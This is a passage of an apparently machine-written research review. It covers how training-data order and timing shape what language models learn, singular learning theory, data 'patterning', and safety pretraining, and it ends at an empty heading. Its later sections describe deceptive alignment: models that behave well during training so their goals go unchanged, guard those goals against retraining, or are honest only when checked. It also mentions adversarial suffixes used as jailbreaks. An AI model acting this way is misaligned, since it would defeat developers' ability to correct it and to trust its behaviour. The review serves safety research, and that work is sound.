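In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a longer-lasting advantage in a model with 1.5 billion weights. They moved 1.2 billion tokens, chosen to help this kind of circuit form, to the start of a 100-billion-token run without changing the total data. The model reached the ordinary run's final validation performance after 82 billion tokens and was still ahead at the end. The new order let the model match a repeated token to its earlier occurrence sooner in training, but in both runs this ability appeared after the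 ability to link a token to the one before it.

Some effects of early data may not show until training changes again. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models that were trained on one language and then switched completely to another. The first language left traces inside the models that could help with later learning, even where no measurable skill remained. This resembles cryptic variation, in that two models might pass the same tests at one stage but respond differently to the next phase of data because their early data differed.

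However, earlier is not always better. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), a large share of code helped when introduced early but hurt when introduced late. *PRISM* (2026), by contrast, reports the best results from late midtraining in a 3-billion-weight model, although the later checkpoints may simply have been better to start with. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), large specialist collections are worth using from the beginning, but small ones are better saved for later.

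### Order, timing or neither

A curriculum can probably change the order in which a model learns two skills if neither depends on the other. In the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, stronger patterns develop first, and the data mixture sets their strength. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies this to specialized data, where a pattern of strength β that appears in a share α of the training data has an effective strength of αβ. Suppose a common pattern has strength 2 and a specialized one has strength 10 in its own data. If a tenth of the mixture is specialized, the specialized pattern has an effective strength of 1, and the network half-learns it at time 3.45, after the common pattern at 1.90. If the share rises to three tenths, the effective strength is 3, and the network half-learns the specialized pattern at about 1.33, before the common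 one. This ignores any weakening of the common pattern as its share falls, which would delay that pattern and widen the gap.

If one skill is built out of another, we should expect a curriculum to change only the timing, as it did for the two steps of the circuit in Chen and colleagues' runs. A developer might still want to arrange the data in the order of the skills. In *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 70 million weights on several skills, always giving the most data to those furthest below their pass marks. They then used the resulting schedule to train a model with 12 billion weights. On one set of tasks, the larger model reached every pass mark in all eight runs with 39 per cent fewer tokens than with an even mixture. On another set, the reversed schedule saved only 6 per cent as many tokens as the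 original. These results are encouraging for developers who hope to learn an order from small models, but they may not carry over to pretraining, because the tasks were narrow and the training was brief. The eight ordinary runs on the first set used only about 825,000 tokens in total.

Developers could also try to delay a skill by withholding the data that teach it. In the linear theory this works, because a pattern that is absent from the data has strength zero and never develops. But language models can develop skills from data that seem unrelated to them. Shinnick and colleagues' models got better at linking facts after training with piles of meaningless symbols, and Fittschen and colleagues obtained much of the early benefit for English by training on German or Turkish. Keeping a subject out of the early data therefore doesn't guarantee that the related skill won't develop before its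 planned stage, and developers would still have to test for it from the start.

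## Can training data be chosen to produce a given internal structure?

In small models, researchers have calculated which training data to add or remove to strengthen a chosen circuit, nearly prevent it from forming, or favour one rule over another. A curriculum, by contrast, changes when a model sees its data and isn't usually designed to produce a particular mechanism. Attempts to target a mechanism have only partly worked so far. Only one experiment made every run learn the same rule, and that rule generalized worse than the alternative.

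The calculations come from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. It covers models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function, including neural networks.

### Room to move

Suppose a network has two weights, *u* and *v*, and its output depends only on their sum. Raising *u* by 0.1 and lowering *v* by 0.1 leaves the output unchanged. If the loss is (*u* + *v*)², it is lowest everywhere on the line *u* + *v* = 0 rather than at a single point.

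The local learning coefficient measures this freedom. Take all the settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own, and let *V*(ε) be the volume they fill. Leaving out a slowly changing factor, the volume shrinks with ε as

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ

where *c* is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. A direction in which the loss rises with the square of the distance adds ½ to λ. If the loss rises only with the fourth power, the direction adds ¼, and if the loss stays flat, it adds nothing. In the example, λ is ½ although there are two weights. A low coefficient means that the solution leaves its weights a lot of freedom, and the theory counts such a solution as simple.

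The coefficient matters for an ideal Bayesian learner, which gives every setting of the weights a probability and shifts that probability towards settings that predict the data well. After *n* examples, the settings in a region that still count are those with a loss within about 1/*n* of the best one there. They fill a volume of about *n*^(−λ), so the region's total probability is proportional to about e^(−*nL*) *n*^(−λ), where *L* is its lowest loss. Minus the logarithm of this is the free energy,

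*F* ≈ *nL* + λ ln *n*

and the learner prefers the region where it is lowest.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.45 and a coefficient of 60. After 1,000 examples, B's better fit lowers its free energy by 50 relative to A's, but its higher coefficient raises it by 345, so A has the lower free energy and the learner settles on it. The advantage of B's better fit grows in proportion to the number of examples, *n*, while the penalty for its higher coefficient grows only with the logarithm of *n*. The two balance at about 9,100 examples. Beyond that point B has the lower free energy, and the learner enters a new stage even though the kind of data hasn't changed.

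When two solutions have the same loss, the odds in favour of the simpler one are roughly *n* to the power of the difference between their coefficients. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 1, the odds are about 1,000 to 1.

### Stages that the loss hides

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such stages in a two-layer language model with 3 million weights. At checkpoints throughout training, they took random steps from the current weights, with a pull towards low loss and back towards the checkpoint. They estimated the local learning coefficient from the average rise in loss. They drew a boundary wherever the estimate levelled off, which divided training into five stages.

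An earlier version of the study, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), compares these stages with Waddington's landscape and gives the changes in loss and in the coefficient:

| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in coefficient | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer phrases; use of word position |
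| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing that the team could identify |

The loss fell in every stage, so it barely showed where one stage ended and the next began. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before there was any measurable sign of the circuit in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

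Hoogland and colleagues also trained a much smaller transformer to work out a numerical rule from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the coefficient fell, and the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. A developer who tested it only on typical inputs would have missed the decline.

Other seeds produced similar stages. But the match between the stages and the model's abilities is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team drew the boundaries first and then searched for changes that fitted them. A model changes in many ways over thousands of steps, so such a search will often find some that fit. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that the stages are universal, or that changes in the coefficient cause changes in the model. They also cannot fully explain why the coefficient fell during some periods, since the usual theories describe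 models that become steadily more complex.

The coefficient is harder to use in larger models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how a Pythia model with a billion weights matches brackets. They identified the circuit responsible by switching off parts of the model, then measured the loss surface around all 144 parts at 154 checkpoints. The standard estimation method moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the loss surface near the checkpoint.

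Ji and colleagues therefore used a method that stays where the predictions hold. Outside the circuit, changes in the number of tightly constrained directions correlated at .47 with changes in a part's effect on the predictions. The correlation was only .09 inside the circuit, because those parts grew stronger along directions that were already constrained. A developer who watched only this count could miss the circuit's growth.

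### The right moment for an example

If a model learns in stages, the same training example may help at one stage and harm at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* by measuring influence, which is how the loss on one example would change if training gave slightly more weight to another.

They began with the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, which learns broad categories before narrow ones. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, giving "dog" more weight in training helped it learn about "sparrow", since both are animals. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, the extra weight made it worse at "sparrow". The team confirmed the pattern by retraining the network without particular examples. Leaving an example out for a short time did the most damage when its measured influence was at its peak.

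The theory explains why influence should peak between stages. Suppose a Bayesian learner gives probability π to its old solution and 1 − π to a new one, and that the two solutions differ in loss by Δ₁ on one example and Δ₂ on another. The uncertainty about which solution is right adds

π(1 − π) Δ₁Δ₂

to the covariance of the two losses, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when the learner is evenly split but only 0.09 when it is 90 per cent sure. The examples with the largest peaks are therefore those on which the old and new solutions disagree most.

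Lee and colleagues then trained language models with 3 million parameters, giving tokens that complete a repeated sequence 4 times their usual weight for 500 steps at different points in training. In an ordinary run, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight before step 1,500 delayed them or stopped stable ones from forming, and extra weight from step 2,000 to 2,500 made little difference. When the extra weight came at step 4,000 or 5,000, the heads formed as early as step 5,000. Because all the runs had the same initial parameters and data order, timing explains the differences between them, but the experiment can't show whether another seed would have the same sensitive period.

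### Working backwards from the model to the data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, turned these measurements into a method for choosing data. They start from a susceptibility, a term from physics that here means how much an internal measurement of the model responds to a small change in the training data.

Let μ be a list of internal measurements, such as how tightly the data constrain each attention head, and let *h* describe the mixture of training data. For small changes,

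dμ = χ d*h*

where χ is a table of susceptibilities with one row for each measurement and one column for each kind of data. The equation predicts how the measurements will change if a developer changes the data slightly. Patterning solves it in the other direction:

d*h* = χ† dμ

The developer chooses a change in the model, dμ, and the formula gives the smallest change in the data that should produce it. χ† is the pseudoinverse of χ, which substitutes for the inverse when a matrix has no exact one.

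Suppose a single measurement rises by 2 for each unit of extra code and by 1 for each unit of extra fiction. To raise it by 1, a developer could add half a unit of code. The formula instead gives 0.4 units of code and 0.2 of fiction, which also raises the measurement by 1 (2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2). The overall change, the square root of 0.4² + 0.2², is then about 0.45 instead of 0.5. No mixture can change a measurement that none of the available data affect.

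Wang and Murfet fill in the table without a new training run for every kind of data. They sample weight settings near those of a trained model, as in estimating the coefficient, and record the internal measurement and the loss on each example at each setting. The susceptibility is minus the covariance between that measurement and the example's loss relative to the average loss. If settings that fit an example unusually well also have a high measurement, giving that example more weight in training should move the model towards those settings and raise the measurement.

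### Strengthening or suppressing a circuit

Wang and Murfet tried this on the induction circuit, in a model with the same design as Hoogland and colleagues' language model. They calculated the susceptibility of each of the model's 16 attention heads to each token in a large sample of text. The second-strongest pattern in this table of susceptibilities linked tokens that complete a repeated sequence to the heads in the induction circuit. According to the formula, they could therefore strengthen or weaken the circuit by giving those tokens more or less weight in the loss.

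They gave the tokens most closely tied to the pattern a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models at each setting. At a weight of 0, almost no induction heads formed. At 2 and 4, the heads formed earlier and became stronger than at the normal weight of 1. Models trained at 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained at 4 often had three.

The effect was clear and in the predicted direction, but four runs are too few to show that it is reliable. As a side effect, removing the induction tokens changed how the heads responded to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets. In the runs that Wang and Murfet compared, the normal weighting gave the lowest loss on ordinary text.

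The experiment also doesn't show that the calculation was necessary. Anyone who knows what induction heads do might guess that a model needs repeated sequences to develop them, and Lee and colleagues picked out the relevant tokens with a simple rule. In a side experiment, Wang and Murfet changed a model's structure with a hand-designed edit to the training text. They turned half of the closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50, and the retrained model organized its responses to the brackets by how many came before, much as the original model did for spaces. Measuring enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model, though Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall as models grow.

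Multiplying the weight by 4 throughout training sped up the circuit's development, but in Lee and colleagues' experiment the same factor did harm when applied only early in training. The later benefit may have outweighed the early harm. The two teams also chose their tokens differently, so only a direct comparison could settle why the results differed.

### Choosing between two rules

Strengthening a circuit is easier than controlling which of two rules a model learns when both fit the training data. Two rules fit the training data of Zhao and colleagues' question-forming networks, and some of the networks learned the cruder one. Wang and Murfet tried to control which rule transformers learn for judging whether a string of brackets is properly nested, as in "(())".

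One possible rule checks whether the brackets are nested correctly, and another checks only whether there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The string "))((" has equal numbers of each but isn't nested correctly. The training data left out all such strings, so both rules gave the right answer on every training example. The excluded strings were then used as a test, on which a model that checks nesting scores near 1 and a model that only counts brackets scores near 0.

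Since both rules fit perfectly, the theory predicts that a Bayesian learner will prefer the one with the lower local learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for examples that would raise the coefficient of one rule more than that of the other. In the simplest case, the formula for favouring nesting changes the weight of example *x* in proportion to

χ_count(*x*) − χ_nest(*x*)

where each χ is the effect of extra weight on *x* on that rule's coefficient. They measured this gap on 1,024 training strings, using three models that had learned mostly to nest and three that had learned mostly to count.

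Two kinds of string stood out, "almost nested" and "almost equal". Almost nested strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(())))". Adding more of them should make nesting more complex and favour counting. Almost equal strings have two extra brackets of one kind, and their closing brackets tend to outnumber the opening ones partway through. Adding more of these should favour nesting. Both rules reject both kinds of string, so adding them gives a model no direct evidence about which rule is right.

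Wang and Murfet made one new training set with almost nested strings and another with almost equal strings, then trained 100 models on each, using ten seeds and ten data orders. With the original data, the average score on the excluded strings was 0.310. Adding almost nested strings reduced it to 0.004, and all 100 models learned to count. Adding almost equal strings raised it only to 0.497, although they replaced about two thirds of the negative examples, while the almost nested strings replaced just over a third.

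The intended mechanism also failed in the second case. The almost equal strings should have raised the coefficient of counting. Instead they lowered the coefficients of both rules, nesting's much more than counting's. This still favoured nesting, but not for the reason Wang and Murfet had calculated. They suggest that the changes to the data were too large for the equation, which holds only for small changes. They attribute the weaker result to almost equal strings already being fairly common, so extra copies had less effect.

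By the working definition, only the almost nested data canalized the choice of rule, and they fixed it on counting, the rule that generalizes worse. Most models already learned to count, so this change strengthened an existing tendency. The almost equal data pushed models towards nesting, which made the outcome harder to predict. If each model had followed one of the two rules completely, two runs would have matched about 57 per cent of the time on the original data and about 50 per cent on the almost equal data. A developer who moves some runs away from a bad rule has improved the odds, but still can't rely on the next run to avoid it.

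### What patterning assumes

A developer who uses patterning must already know which structure to aim for. Wang and Murfet had models of both kinds and used the excluded strings to tell them apart. A developer who had those strings and their correct labels could simply add them to the training data, where counting would give wrong answers. Patterning would be more useful where no such examples exist, for instance if one model is honest and another is honest only when someone can check. But the developer would then also lack an easy way to find the two models to compare. Wang and Murfet propose constraints such as having no part of a model respond to patterns of deception, but have not tested any.

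The method also assumes that training by gradient descent reaches the same result as a Bayesian learner would, which Wang and Murfet call a hypothesis with some support. One reason to doubt it is that the order of a fixed set of examples often affects what a real network learns, but doesn't affect an ideal Bayesian learner's final conclusions. For example, Shinnick and colleagues' artificial task helped most when it came before all the text.

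Wang and Murfet also fixed the data before each run began. If an example can help in one stage and do harm in the next, a fixed weighting will be wrong for part of the run. They plan a version that measures the model during training and adjusts the data as the model develops. That would be closer to canalization, because it could correct a run that had begun to drift.

### Larger models

In later work, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 15 million weights to generate grids in which filled cells form a connected path from bottom to top. The susceptibilities suggested that the model would learn to make such paths more easily from sparser grids. When the team retrained it, models given more of the sparse grids learned faster, and models given more of the dense ones learned more slowly. The susceptibilities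 had correctly predicted which data would speed up learning, but they did not predict which mechanism the model would use.

The largest test so far is *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), which used a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning, and many give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers even when they are wrong. The team measured this bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the longer or more formatted answer is correct in the easy comparisons and wrong in the hard ones. They calculated a new weight for each of 74,508 training pairs, aiming to make the model worse on the easy comparisons and better on the hard ones. About 5 per cent of these weights were negative, so the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs.

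Over five seeds, average accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent on the hard comparisons and fell from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent on the easy ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Weighting by length alone did far worse, which supports the calculation better than the induction experiment does. However, there was a large side effect on easy comparisons about safety questions that a model should answer, where accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent. The team traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs.

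Wang and colleagues targeted benchmark losses rather than a known circuit, so their result doesn't show that the internal structure of a large model can be chosen. It does show that a change can improve an average while making runs vary more. The standard deviation between seeds rose from 0.3 to 3.0 points on the easy comparisons, from 1.2 to 2.5 on the hard ones, and from 1.1 to 8.9 on the safety questions where accuracy collapsed.

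The same data weights, without being recalculated, reduced the bias in related models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and they worked partly in a model from another family. This is encouraging for developers who want to use small models to learn how to train large ones. But so far the method has worked only for a bias that an existing benchmark could measure.

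## Why might the order of stages matter for safety?

A good disposition is easier to teach and check while a model is still too weak to deceive its developers. The order of learning therefore matters for safety if the disposition lasts as the model grows more capable. Otherwise, a predictable order does little more than help developers decide which tests to prepare.

The main worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that training won't change its goal. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) repeats an example of a robot that is being trained to go to location A but wants to go to location B. If it went to B, training would change its goal, so it goes to A until training ends and then goes to B. During training, it looks exactly like an obedient robot. A robot that knew nothing about its training would go to B, and the trainers could correct it.

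The case for ordered stages rests on four premises:

1. Developers can check some early stages with the tools they have at the time.
2. Dispositions that a model acquires early shape what it learns later.
3. Developers can make dangerous capabilities, and the model's awareness of being trained and tested, arrive after good dispositions.
4. Later training does not undo those dispositions.

The argument depends on all four, and nobody has tested them together. Much of the debate dates from 2022 and 2023, when language models were far weaker than they are now.

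### Checking a model that has nothing to hide

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) argues for inspecting models early. If developers find that a model is deceptive and train against it, they may only teach the model to deceive more carefully, because that is a smaller change than giving it a new goal. Earlier in training, a model has only proxies, which are rough stand-ins for the intended goal, and it has no reason to hide anything. In one experiment with the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the model learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Trainers could expose this proxy by moving the coin.

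To test whether early checks work, researchers could plant bad proxies in some early checkpoints and see how many testers find without being told where to look. A harder problem is that a weak model may pass a test only because it lacks the ability to fail. A model that cannot plan cannot plot against anyone, so the absence of plotting is no evidence of a good disposition. The test has to use something the model can already do. In CoinRun, testers can move the coin and see whether the model still goes to it, but the equivalent test for honesty is much less clear.

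Developmental interpretability, the research programme behind the work on local learning coefficients and stages, also suggests when developers should test a model. A model changes slowly between transitions, so its recent past is a fair guide to its near future. This is not true during a transition, so developers should watch for transitions and test the model when they happen. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares inspecting a finished model to an autopsy and argues that monitoring during training would let developers step in before an unsafe mechanism has formed.

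Kendiukhov's best example is a study of 34 transformers. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, when induction heads formed. Earlier text reduced the models' loss by less than 0.15 before the change and by about 0.4 after it. A developer could schedule a test around a change this regular. But this was a gain in skill, and dispositions may not form as abruptly or as predictably. If a model gradually became less honest, a monitor that detected only abrupt changes would miss it.

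### Does the early model predict the finished one?

An early check is useful only if what it finds still holds later. Whether it does depends on path dependence, which is how much the details of a training run affect the final model. When path dependence is high, two runs on the same data can produce different models. Hubinger cites copies of BERT that received the same further training but sometimes behaved very differently on new kinds of examples. When path dependence is low, similar runs all reach the same solution. Hubinger's example is a network that generalizes late on an arithmetic task but always settles on the exact method, whatever it was doing before.

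Hubinger also cites research comparing gradient descent with drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit the data. The two methods found particular solutions with similar probabilities, which suggests that the training path has little effect on which solution is found. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought that either view could be right. The seed experiments since then don't settle the question, because the seed barely affects average scores but sometimes affects which of two rules a model learns.

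Path dependence combines two separate questions, whether a training run resembles other runs and whether the middle of a run predicts its end. Staged training needs both to be true. Hubinger allows that they can be, although people often assume a trade-off in which early accidents make runs differ but also fix each run's future. The early model would also need Waddington's "limited responsiveness", so that developers could still teach it.

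Suppose that half of all training runs pick up a bad goal. If the goal is settled by the midpoint and a test can detect it, developers can abandon the bad runs there, and they need the equivalent of 1.5 full runs on average to get a good model. If the goal is settled only at the end, they need 2. That saving is modest, but more importantly, the developers find the bad goal while the model is still weak.

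Direct evidence would come from giving two copies of an early model different dispositions, training both on the same data from then on, and comparing the finished models in situations the early training didn't cover. Kendiukhov describes similar evidence about knowledge, from research in which models formed circuits for new facts much more efficiently when the facts related to concepts they already had.

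### Values that build on earlier values

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, gives a reason to expect the same of values. According to the theory, values are influences on decisions. They build up through rewards and become active in particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke, and this contributes to a lasting value.

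In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner (2022) imagines training a robot to value diamonds. The robot starts with a pretrained network that already has a concept of diamonds. Trainers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching other things, which strengthens a simple rule to go to any diamond it sees. The robot doesn't yet know about its training, so it cannot be faking this behavior. The tasks then get harder, but each still ends at a diamond. When the robot solves a maze, its interest in diamonds has helped it reach the end, so the update strengthens that interest along with the new skill. By the time the robot understands how training works, it wants to keep valuing diamonds and avoids anything that would change this.

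Turner's story depends on the right value forming first and staying stronger than other values. But rewards for solving hard problems also strengthen any other value that helps solve them, and the robot does come to value power for its own sake. Turner also asks whether the original value would survive a change in how the robot understands itself. If it found out that it runs on a server farm, for example, it might be unclear what being "near" a diamond means. The robot eventually kills everyone and makes diamonds, which Turner accepts because the exercise is only about whether a chosen value can last.

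*The shard theory alignment scheme* includes a bet that the values a system learns depend systematically on how it was trained. If so, developers could find those regularities and use them to canalize values. But the evidence from people is less secure than it looks. *Shard theory*, a 2024 comparison with psychology and neuroscience, finds that the theory fits simple conditioning but leaves out top-down influences, which may make human values less tied to the situations where they formed.

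### Which comes first, good goals or awareness?

Hubinger's first account of how a deceptive model could arise assumes high path dependence, so the order of learning decides the outcome. It also assumes training demanding enough to give the model an exact representation of the trainers' goal. For the model's own goal to match theirs, training must perfect its proxy goals before the model learns about its own training. Hubinger thinks this is very unlikely for a complicated goal, because each improvement to a proxy helps less than the last. Training therefore improves the proxies and the model's knowledge of the world together, and most of the early gains come from knowledge.

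The model then learns how its training works while its goal is still slightly wrong, such as collecting anything round and gold during the current task. Extending that goal to all time would greatly improve its performance, because the model could then work out that it should do whatever the trainers want for now and collect round gold things later. Hubinger also considers a model that defers to the trainers' wishes, which avoids the need for perfect proxies. But training would have to specify whose wishes count, and how. Otherwise the model could defer to the wrong target, like a duckling that follows the first thing it sees when that isn't its mother.

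Gradient descent, usually in its stochastic form (SGD), has to make such changes in small steps. Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, questions whether each step would improve the score, since a goal that reaches slightly further into the future may not make the model any better at its task. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that deception requires both long-term goals and awareness of training, and that neither contributes to deception without the other.

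In the simplest version of Wheaton's argument, the benefit of deception is *ga*, where *g* measures how far ahead the model's goals reach and *a* measures how much it knows about its training. Increasing *g* raises the benefit at rate *a*, and increasing *a* raises it at rate *g*, so when both are zero, this benefit doesn't push training to increase either. But the linear network of Saxe and colleagues contains the same kind of product, and its patterns grew from tiny starting values after a long delay. The model's knowledge of its training may also grow because it helps with ordinary tasks. The argument is stronger if, as Wheaton also believes, making goals slightly longer-term lowers the model's score until they reach past the end of training.

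Developers could still try to get good goals in place before awareness, and Carlsmith regards this as an important way to reduce the risk. He gives several reasons why it might fail:

- The training may not be varied enough to expose every bad goal.
- Developers may not know when awareness arrives, or be able to control it.
- A model trained on text may be close to awareness already, because it has read so much about how models are trained.
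- A bad goal may form after awareness, for example when the model starts to reflect on what it wants.

The problem with text has become more pressing since then, because current models often recognize when they are being tested. Models also learn what people value and how people deceive one another from the same text, so developers can't easily teach one without the other. And understanding human values takes considerable capability, such as knowing enough about lying to see why a white lie is sometimes kind.

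Wheaton sees this last point as a reason for optimism, because pretraining teaches a model what people mean by following instructions and behaving ethically before it has any long-term goals. Further training then only has to direct the model towards a concept it already has. On this view, some capabilities should come early, and the danger is that a model develops long-term goals before it understands what its trainers want. The third premise is then easier to satisfy, since developers would need to delay only particular capabilities, such as long-range planning. But a model can understand a value without holding it. To support the premise, researchers would have to show, over many runs and several model sizes, that a model reliably acts on the value before it can plan far ahead or recognize its situation.

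### If every route leads to the same place

In the second account, Hubinger assumes low path dependence, so training finds the simplest solution whatever the route. Hubinger divides a model into its knowledge of the world, a planning procedure and a goal. Any successful model needs about the same knowledge and planning, so models differ mainly in their goals. Specifying a goal that captures everything the trainers want takes a lot of information. But a deceptive model can have any long-term goal, however simple, because it can use its knowledge to work out what the trainers want.

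Suppose each extra bit of information in a solution halves its chance of being the one that training finds. If the deceptive goal is 10 bits shorter, training favours it by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. Hubinger doesn't know how large the gap is, but thinks developers might overcome 10 bits, while 10,000 might require a fundamentally different kind of training. The deceptive model also has to do extra reasoning, which would count against it if training favoured fast solutions. Hubinger expects developers to avoid favouring speed because it makes models generalize badly. Carlsmith points out that the extra reasoning may also need extra machinery in the weights, in which case the deceptive model might not be simpler.

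Canalization would have to work differently under each account. If the route matters, developers need to make sure that good goals form before awareness, and to keep accidents from changing that order. If only simplicity matters, the runs are already canalized towards one end state, and delaying awareness only delays the result. Developers would then have to change which solution training favours, for example through the data or a regularizer, as Wang and Murfet tried with their bracket rules. An early check could also be misleading, because further training might replace the model that passed it with a different one.

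*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) restates the problem using the local learning coefficient. Even if the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly, a simpler, misaligned solution with a higher loss may have lower free energy until the model has seen enough data. If gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner, an assumption that patterning also relies on, a model may pass through a misaligned stage and then leave it. The early stages would then be the worst, and safety would depend on keeping the model weak until they had passed.

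The same formula allows the opposite order. Suppose that graders sometimes reward lies they don't notice, so that being honest only when someone can check has a loss 0.001 lower than always being honest. Suppose also that it is more complex, with a coefficient 5 higher. The two free energies are equal when 0.001*n* = 5 ln *n*, at about 54,500 examples. Before that point, the formula favors always being honest, and a check would correctly find the learner honest. After it, the formula favors being honest only when someone can check, even though the graders are no worse than before.

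### Would a good disposition last?

If a model's goal stops changing during training, whatever disposition it has by then, good or bad, should last. Hubinger argues that this happens once a model pursues the highest reward its abilities allow, because changing its goal can't raise the reward any further. Carlsmith, in *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, calls this the crystallization hypothesis and doubts it. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. Throughout, a machine reinforces whatever the altruist's brain was doing when the stacking went well. Even if the altruist tries as hard as possible to stack well, the machine may gradually instil a love of well-stacked bricks, because skills and values are not stored separately.

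Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with a further objection. If a model behaves well in training only so that it can make paperclips later, a goal of making staples would lead to the same behaviour and the same reward. Training therefore doesn't favour the original goal over the other, and the goal may drift. A model that expected this drift might have no reason to pretend.

A good disposition is less likely to drift if training keeps rewarding it, because a model that moved away from it would score lower. But this holds only in the situations that training includes. If later training never rewards honesty about things that nobody can check, that kind of honesty can drift as freely as the paperclip goal. Good results on ordinary tests after further training would therefore be weak evidence that a disposition had lasted. Stronger evidence would come from testing models trained from several random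 seeds in situations where lying would benefit the model and it has reason to believe that nobody will find out.

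## When should safety training start, and does its effect last?

Safety training can start well after pretraining begins and still work, and some of its effect survives further training. This partly supports two premises of the argument for ordered stages, that early dispositions shape later ones and that later training doesn't undo them. But the main pretraining experiments used small models and apparently only one run per condition, and other researchers have undone good behaviour with very little data.

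Most developers leave safety to post-training, when they turn the pretrained model into an assistant. They could also put safety material in the pretraining text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that this cut the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent on standard tests. In *Beyond Safe Data*, researchers inserted short comments throughout the pretraining text about the safety of the passages before them, which made later attempts to corrupt the model less successful. Neither team determined when such material should first appear.

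### From the start, from the middle or never

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each. They introduced the safety material at the start, after 20 per cent of training, after 60 per cent, or never. Before it was introduced, the models trained only on text that had passed a safety filter, so the model that never received the material trained on filtered text throughout, rather than on the raw web.

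The safety material, which came from *Safety Pretraining*, was of three kinds:

- **Rewritten text.** Another language model rewrote harmful pages so that they kept the facts but explained the danger.
- **Refusals.** The most harmful pages became conversations in which someone asks for help with something dangerous and the assistant declines, gives a reason and sometimes offers a safer alternative.
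- **Warning tags.** A special marker appeared at random points in harmful text, with a 5 per cent chance at each token, so that the model learned to expect the marker in such text.

The team also trained models without the tags. They tested the tagged models with two ways of generating answers. In the standard way, a program repeatedly picks the next token at random from the model's ten most likely choices. In the other, called SafeBeam, the program extends ten answers side by side and discards the half in which the model assigns the highest probability to a warning tag coming next.

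Sam and colleagues plot the attack success rates without giving the values, so the rankings are clearer than the sizes of the differences. With standard answering, the models that were safest immediately after pretraining had received the material from 20 or 60 per cent of the way through pretraining onwards, and the least safe model had never received it. With SafeBeam, the safest model had received it from the start. Both patterns were similar after post-training.

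The team then trained the models on school mathematics problems. Such training is harmless in itself but often weakens a model's refusals. Afterwards, SafeBeam still worked best when safety training had started immediately. With standard answering, starting after about 20 per cent of training worked best, and starting immediately also did well. Starting at 60 per cent no longer had an advantage, so a developer who tested only before the mathematics training might have chosen the wrong starting point.

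The two methods may favour different starting points because SafeBeam relies on the model's ability to recognize harmful text, which a separate program then acts on, while standard answering depends more on what the model tends to do. This fits the finding that simple classifiers could separate harmful from harmless text more easily using the internal activity of models that had started safety training early, especially with tags. Recognizing harm apparently benefits from as much practice as possible, but a disposition to avoid it may not.

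Another test doesn't fit this account. Sam and colleagues searched for strings of characters that, added to a harmful request, made the model likely to begin its answer with "Sure". Against these attacks, SafeBeam worked best in models that had started safety training at 20 or 60 per cent. With standard answering, timing made no noticeable difference.

Early safety material did not make the models less capable overall. Average scores on seven benchmarks were 37.2 per cent for an immediate start, 36.7 for a start at 20 per cent, 35.6 for one at 60 per cent and 36.1 for none. Most of the gap between an immediate start and none comes from one general-knowledge quiz, where the scores were 12.7 and 6.0 per cent. Without that quiz, the two averages differ by 0.2 points. Models that started early also complied slightly more often with harmless requests when they answered in the standard way.

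### Timing or quantity?

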